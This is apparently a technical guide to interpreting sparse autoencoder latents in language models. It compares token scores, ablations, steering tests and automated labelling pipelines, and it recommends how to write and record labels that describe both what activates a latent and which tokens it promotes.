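| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 98% |
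| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 96% |

The effects go in the direction the logit lens predicts, but most are tiny. A change of −0.006 lowers a token's odds by about 0.6%. The averages are larger in late layers and reach −0.62 in layer 39 of Gemma 2 9B. Liu and Deng found much larger effects in the same model, with medians of 1.36 in layer 5 and 7.13 in layer 40, compared with averages of −0.01 and −0.40 here. The two studies chose their latents differently, but part of the gap is probably because one measured effects at a latent's peak and the other at every active position.

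The test also supports a narrower claim than "the latent helps the model predict this token". The latent for "triangle" is active on "triangle", and the test measures the logit for "triangle" as the next token, although the text rarely repeats the word straight away. Removing a latent that points towards a token's embedding could lower that token's logit simply because of the latent's direction. Cho and colleagues checked this by comparing the single-token latents with other latents whose directions were as close as possible to the same embedding. In layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, removing these other latents lowered the logit by 1.3 on average, compared with 1.9 for the single-token latents. Direction therefore seems to account for a good part of the effect in that layer, but not all of it. The single-token latents had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers checked.

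The last column of the table shows how often the token's rank, according to the logit lens at the same layer, stayed within twice its original value after the ablation. A high rate suggests that other latents also support the token. By this measure, most latents in every family look redundant, though the share is higher for LlamaScope (96% to 98%) than for GemmaScope and BatchTopK (62% to 91%). But the LlamaScope latents in Llama 3.1 8B also have the largest median effect on the final logit, so a "redundant" latent can still affect the output. LlamaScope was tested only on Llama-based models, so the effect of the SAE can't be separated from that of the model.

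Comparisons within one model avoid that problem and still find differences. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, ablating the GemmaScope latent for the token "al" changes the token's logit by −0.38, while ablating the BatchTopK latent changes it by −2.72. Across 627 pairs of latents, each pair matched by token, the BatchTopK latents affected the token's rank more. The activation function doesn't seem to be the reason, because a controlled test with dictionaries of equal size found the opposite. In that test, latents that compete for a fixed number of places, as in BatchTopK, had smaller effects than latents with individual thresholds, as in GemmaScope. Cho and colleagues suspect that other parts of the training recipe cause the difference, and they advise repeating the ablations after switching to a different SAE.

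### Selecting latents by their output score

An analyst who wants to steer the model needs to know which of thousands of latents are worth trying. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* selects them with its output score, which takes one forward pass per latent. The researchers run the model on "In my experience," and add ten times the largest activation of any latent on that prompt to the latent they are testing. Among the latent's 20 highest-scoring tokens, they find the one that now ranks highest in the model's prediction. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, the score is the increase in

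$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

compared with the unsteered model. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is above 0.99 for any token in the top 2,000. The score is therefore close to the probability of a single token.

The input score is instead computed from text that activates the latent. As in Lee and colleagues' tests, it is the share of the most strongly activating tokens that are on the latent's list, which here contains its 20 highest-scoring tokens. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Latents in the middle scored low on both, and those in the last third had high output scores and low input scores.

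A latent in layer 8 with "Primary" and "PRIMARY" among its top tokens has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strong steering with this latent made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 with "hair" at the top of its token list has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Moderate steering with this latent produced fluent text about a girl's hair.

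To measure the gain from selecting latents by output score, the researchers generated 20-token continuations of 50 neutral openings and counted how many of the latent's top tokens appeared in each. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score above 0.9. Requiring a score of only 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents and raised the average by about 0.4. Removing the same number at random made no real difference. Some of this gain is built in, because the score and the count both increase when the latent's own top tokens become more likely.

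AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. It pairs each latent with a concept, and a language model rates whether the steered text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, as AxBench first reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
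| Only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* reports a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's original figures. The repeated run scored higher than those figures even without selection, perhaps because it used different instructions or because the ratings are unstable. Compared with that run, selection improved the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. That is still worthwhile for a test that takes so little compute, though asking the model for the concept worked about twice as well.

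*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing latents only by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour is consistently suboptimal for steering. Latents with directions close to that of a probe for the behaviour often steer about as well as the top-ranked ones, perhaps because the SAE has split one concept across several latents.

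### Strong effects on one token, weak overlap across 25

Liu and Deng found that ablating a coherent latent has a large effect on its top token, but Lee and colleagues found that a latent's 25 highest-scoring tokens include few of the 25 that rise most under steering. These results are compatible, partly because Liu and Deng selected latents with coherent tokens and used the passages that activate those latents most, while Lee and colleagues sampled latents at random and steered them on neutral prompts.

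Overlap is also a stricter measure than ablation. An ablation tests whether one token's logit changes more than it does when another latent is ablated. Full overlap requires that token and 24 others to outrank the rest of a vocabulary of about 262,000. Suppose a latent directly raises its top token's logit by 3 and the next 24 by 0.3 to 0.5, and later layers then add random changes to every token's logit, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The top token still rises the most, but chance alone lifts about 25 unrelated tokens by more than 1.1, so the other 24 will rarely be in the top 25. The overlap would be about 4%, close to the average in layer 13 of Gemma 3 1B, even though the latent strongly promotes its top token.

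Later layers can also replace the top token with a related one. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with a layer 18 latent whose top token is "contact" made the model repeat "lenses", which is much further down the latent's list. Steering with a layer 13 latent that has forms of "enter" at the top of its list produced "into". *SAEs Are Good for Steering* found this pattern mainly in latents with high input scores, where the generated words tended to be ones that often occur with the top token. For such a latent, the tokens to test should include both its top tokens and the words that usually follow them.

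## Writing a label for the latent

After the scores, tests and interventions, the analyst writes the label. The automatic labels on public dashboards usually describe only when a latent is active, so the analyst has to add how it affects the output.

### How automatic labelling works

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they pick 40 passages of 32 tokens, mark the tokens on which it is active and list the activations. An explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, reads the passages and writes a short description of what they share. This costs about $200 for a million latents.

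Another model then scores the label. In a detection test, it reads the label and some new passages, and decides which passages activate the latent. In a fuzzing test, some tokens in the passages are marked, and it decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Random labels score about 51% on both tests, and typical labels about 75%. Scoring costs far more than labelling, and fuzzing alone costs about $6,800 per million latents.

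The choice of passages affects the label. One latent is active on "buffer", but also on "buff" and "Buffy". When the explainer was given only the most strongly activating passages, its label mentioned only buffers and scored 80% on fuzzing. With passages from the whole range of activations, the label covered the other words too and scored 95%. For another latent, the wider sample made the pattern harder to find. The top passages led to a label about food and leftovers that scored 89%, while the wider sample led to a vague one about prepositions and possession that scored 57%. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the explainer ten passages that activate the latent and, for comparison, ten random ones that don't.

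The label also depends on the explainer model. For latent 18262 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia has two labels that seem incompatible: "words related to technology and programming", from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and "verbs and proper nouns that indicate existence or identity", from GPT-4o mini.

### Labels that omit the output

Even an accurate label can leave out a latent's effect on the next token. One latent on Neuronpedia has the automatic label "the name 'Max' in various contexts". Its highest-scoring tokens include "imus" (1.42), "imil" (1.23), "imize" (1.17), " Payne" (1.01) and "imal" (1.01). After "Max", these give "Maximus", "Maximil" (the start of "Maximilian"), "Maximize", "Max Payne" (a video game character) and "Maximal". The label may correctly describe when the latent is active, but it leaves out that the latent promotes continuations of "Max". Detection and fuzzing can't reveal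 this omission, because both only test whether the label predicts activations.

Labels can also omit obvious properties of the activating text. Andrylie and colleagues labelled their language-specific latents with Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, and the labels got typical scores, with medians of 75% on detection and 76% on fuzzing. But the labels for two English-specific latents in the last layer don't mention English. One describes conversational fragments and filler words, and the other describes structural elements of factual writing. In late layers, the top tokens of language-specific latents tend to come from the latent's own language, so a token list might have supplied the word "English".

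### Putting promoted tokens in the prompt

The obvious remedy is to show the explainer the token scores, as an earlier version of the same pipeline did. That version, which the research group EleutherAI published in July 2024, computed $W_U d_i$ for each latent and added the top tokens to the prompt. Its step-by-step instructions included listing the tokens that the latent boosts.

Giving the explainer extra information did not significantly improve detection or fuzzing scores for either GPT-2 or Llama 3 8B. The explainer tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels. But this is weak evidence against using promoted tokens, because the scores don't measure whether a label describes the output.

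When the explainer, Llama 3 70B, labeled latent L4_12420 in a Pythia model from its activating text, it found only function words and punctuation with nothing in common. The top tokens were " her", " she", " herself" and other forms of the same pronouns, and the explainer then revised its label to include them. EleutherAI gives the correct label as "this feature promotes gendered pronouns". To do well on a detection test with that label, a scorer would have to work out where Pythia is about to predict a gendered pronoun.

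Paulo and colleagues later built a score for labels of this kind. They had found a latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its input. Their intervention score compares text that the model generates with and without an intervention on the latent. With $z$ for the label and $p$ for a scorer model's probability, it is

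$$S = \mathbb{E}[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})].$$

If a label has a log probability of −12 after ordinary text and −9 after steered text, it scores 3, so the steered text makes the label about 20 times as probable. Scores are comparable only between interventions of equal strength, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's normal predictions. A strong enough intervention makes the model repeat the same words every time, which any explainer can describe.

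In that layer, labels for a trained SAE scored higher than randomly assigned labels. The intervention scores also had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so latents that were harder to label from the text that activates them were, on average, a little easier to label from their effects. This result comes from only one layer, but it is a reason not to discard a latent just because its automatic label scores badly.

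### Labels from text and tokens compared

The most direct comparison comes from Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They had GPT-4o mini write labels from three kinds of evidence:

- MaxAct uses the passages that activate the latent most strongly.
- VocabProj uses the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens, after passing the decoder direction through the final norm.
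- TokenChange runs the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens, fixes the latent at a high activation, and lists the 20 tokens at each end of the ranking by average change in logit. Unlike VocabProj, it includes the response of later layers.

They then tested each label against the latent's inputs and outputs. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the latent's average activation was higher on the first five. A label fails if its latent stays inactive on all ten sentences, so pass rates can fall well below 50%.

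For the output test, the researchers steered the model with the latent on three open prompts, such as "I think", at four strengths. They did the same with two random latents. They then gave a judge model the label and the three sets of text and asked it to pick the set that matched the label, which it would get right a third of the time by guessing.

These are the pass rates in percent, averaged over layers, with margins of error of about two to three points:

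| Evidence for the label | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream: input | Output | Gemma 2 2B, MLP: input | Output | Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream: input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text (MaxAct) | 56.6 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 35.1 | 30.3 | 71.8 |
| Token scores (VocabProj) | 50.1 | 56.5 | 20.9 | 37.2 | 18.2 | 64.2 |
| Measured change (TokenChange) | 44.7 | 54.9 | 22.3 | 40.3 | 21.4 | 72.0 |
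| All three in one prompt | 66.6 | 64.9 | 55.7 | 48.7 | 36.0 | 71.2 |
| Three separate labels, joined | 57.7 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 49.9 | 28.5 | 75.4 |

For the MLP latents of Gemma 2 2B, labels based on activating text passed the output test 35.1% of the time, hardly better than guessing. For the residual stream latents of the same model, switching from activating text to token scores lowered the input test score by 6.5 points and raised the output test score by 7.3. Combining all the evidence in one prompt beat each method used alone on both tests in Gemma.

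In the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, labels from activating text scored 71.8% on the output test, well above the 64.2% for token scores and level with TokenChange. This result is an exception to Gur-Arieh and colleagues' conclusion that the two output-based methods beat activating text on that test across all models. Putting all the evidence in one prompt didn't help in this residual stream either. The advantage of token scores therefore depends on the model and its SAE, and probably on depth, since the VocabProj labels did worse in early layers.

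Joining three finished labels worked best on the output test, while giving the explainer all the raw data worked best on the input test. The researchers suggest that concise descriptions are easier to match to generated text, and that longer, more detailed ones are better for writing sentences that activate the latent. A joined label also gives the judge three chances to find a match, which may explain part of its advantage.

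The study did not distinguish between concepts a latent promotes and those it suppresses, so a label such as "words about women" could be accepted for a latent that makes those words less likely. The explainer's prompt also includes the lowest 50 tokens, although they are usually unrelated fragments.

### "Say X" labels and bare token lists

In the attribution graphs that Anthropic published in 2025, the latents' labels distinguish input from output. An attribution graph shows how the latents active on one prompt influence each other and the model's answer. The researchers labelled the latents by hand and gave names of the form "say X" to those that push the model towards a word. For example, when the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" and "say Austin" are separate nodes.

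Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* is an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's automatic labelling for such graphs. The explainer gets the 24 tokens around the latent's highest activation, the token at that peak, and the ten highest-scoring tokens. Neuronpedia recommends this method for more concise labels in its *Circuit Tracer* notes.

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) assigns "Say X" labels differently, based on how latents respond to a set of chosen prompts. These latents were in layer 16.4 on average, while latents that kept their role when the prompt named a different entity were in layer 6.3 on average. This fits the evidence that token scores are more reliable in late layers. But the "Say X" labels are still hypotheses, because the prompts cover only factual recall and the work has not yet confirmed the labels by intervention.

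In 2026, Liu and Deng used the top ten tokens as the description instead of using an explainer model. For latent 7099 in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, the list is "your" and "yours" in several languages, which needs no further explanation. For latent 16382 in the same layer, the list includes "Ex", "EX", "exh", "exc" and "eks", so the theme is a spelling and not a meaning. An explainer that looked for a topic could easily miss that. However, a bare list gives no context. Nobody could tell from "imus" and "imize" alone that the latent is active on "Max".

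### A label record

A one-line label can't include all this evidence, so it helps to keep a short record with it. The last column shows the record for latent 18206, which promotes girls' names. A dash means that Bloom and Lin reported no result.

| Field | What to enter | Latent 18206 |
|---|---|---|
| Activating text | What the passages share, including weakly activating ones, and who or what wrote the description | Female names, most strongly a later piece of a split name, such as "ole" in "Carole"; not active on "ole" alone |
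| Promoted tokens | The top tokens, with scores | Girls' names, including " Nicole", " Louise" and "Lynn"; scores — |
| Suppressed tokens | The lowest tokens, with scores, and whether they have a theme | — |
| Enriched sets | Each set tested, the statistic, the comparison used and the significance after correction | 300 common girls' names, which stood out against 300 boys' names; corrected significance — |
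| Layer and lens | The model, the SAE's position, and the plain or corrected scores | GPT-2 small, residual stream before layer 8; plain scores; tied embeddings |
| Intervention result | The prompts, the strength, and the signed change compared with a control | — |
| Label | One line for each side | Active on female names. Direct effect favours girls' names; not tested by intervention |

The suppressed tokens are easy to add to a label because they come from the same matrix multiplication as the promoted ones. Judging significance takes more work because the threshold has to account for the number of tests. Bloom and Lin tested at least 11 sets on 5,000 latents, or at least 55,000 tests. With a Bonferroni correction, latent 18206 would need a p-value below about 0.0000009. If the test compares the latent's mean scores with those of random directions, reaching that threshold takes a cosine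 of about 0.18 between the latent's decoder direction and the difference between the average unembedding rows of names and non-names.

The missing intervention is the most serious gap, because the embeddings are tied and the latent might only detect girls' names, not promote them. A good test would steer with the latent on prompts like "My sister's name is", where a girl's name is plausible but the latent may be inactive. Ablating the latent on split names would show whether it also helps the model there. Boys' names and other capitalised words would serve as controls. If steering raises only the girls' names, the last line of the record can be changed to "promotes girls' names".

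Some latents have no activating text to record because nobody has found a passage that activates them. Researchers call these latents dead, and they make up as much as 29% of some SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used token lists to search for inputs that would activate 1,850 dead latents. They succeeded with 62% of those from the residual stream but only 9% of those from MLPs. In 73% of the successful cases, the start-of-text marker followed by a single token from the lists was enough. Gemma's tied embeddings probably helped. A passage found this way belongs in the record, with a note that it is artificial.

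### When the two sides disagree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared the text-based and token-based labels of 100 Gemma latents. The two labels were similar for 41% of latents. For 23% they described different aspects that fit together, and for another 23% the tokens expressed a broader concept than the text. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation. The comparison covered only labels that passed both tests, so conflicts are probably more common among latents in general.

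If the promoted tokens naturally follow the activating text, the label should combine the two. The blog post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes a latent in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B that is active on words like "Election", "Inauguration" and "funeral", and whose top tokens are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". The label "After an event, promotes units of time" covers both the activating words and the promoted tokens, and it explains phrases such as "election year". Either half alone would mislead someone who wanted to steer with this latent.

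If the text a latent is active on and the words it promotes differ in scope, the label should describe each separately. For example, "active on bird species; promotes birdwatching terms" is a better label than "birds", which loses the difference.

In a model with tied embeddings, if the promoted tokens are the same tokens the latent is active on, the label should describe only the input, unless the text actually continues with those tokens or an intervention shows that the latent promotes them. A "say X" label is a claim about the output, so it needs evidence from an intervention that X rises more than the control tokens do.

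When a latent's input and output sides are unrelated, it is better to describe them separately than to cover both with a broad phrase such as "various aspects of language". An intervention should determine the description of the output. If it contradicts the token scores, the label should follow the intervention, and the scores should stay in the record as a failed prediction. The record should also include the prompts and strengths that the analyst tried, because the intervention's result applies only to those.

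A label should include the word "suppresses" only if the lowest-scoring tokens share a theme and ablating the latent raises their logits relative to the rest of the vocabulary.

### When to write "no token-level label"

Some latents have no readable effect on particular tokens and should be recorded as having "no token-level label". This description is justified when three checks all find nothing. First, the top tokens have no theme under either the plain scores or a correction suited to the layer. Second, no token set chosen in advance is significant after correction for multiple tests. Third, ablating the latent at positions where it is active doesn't change any coherent group of tokens more than ablating a comparison latent does.

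If the analyst has tried only the plain scores in an early layer, the right entry is a blank, to show that the latent still needs checking. "No token-level label" would mean that someone had already looked and found nothing.

The phrase applies only to the output half. L4_12420 is the opposite case. Its promoted tokens are clear but its activating text shows no pattern, so its label can be "promotes female pronouns; no input pattern found". A latent that steers attention might be labeled "active on the first word of a quotation; no token-level label; ablation changes where later positions attend". Latents that track position in the text are another natural case, because no token in the vocabulary means "near the start". EleutherAI found that these position latents make up less than 0.1% of the latents in any layer of GPT-2, so they can account for only a few of the latents without a readable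 list.
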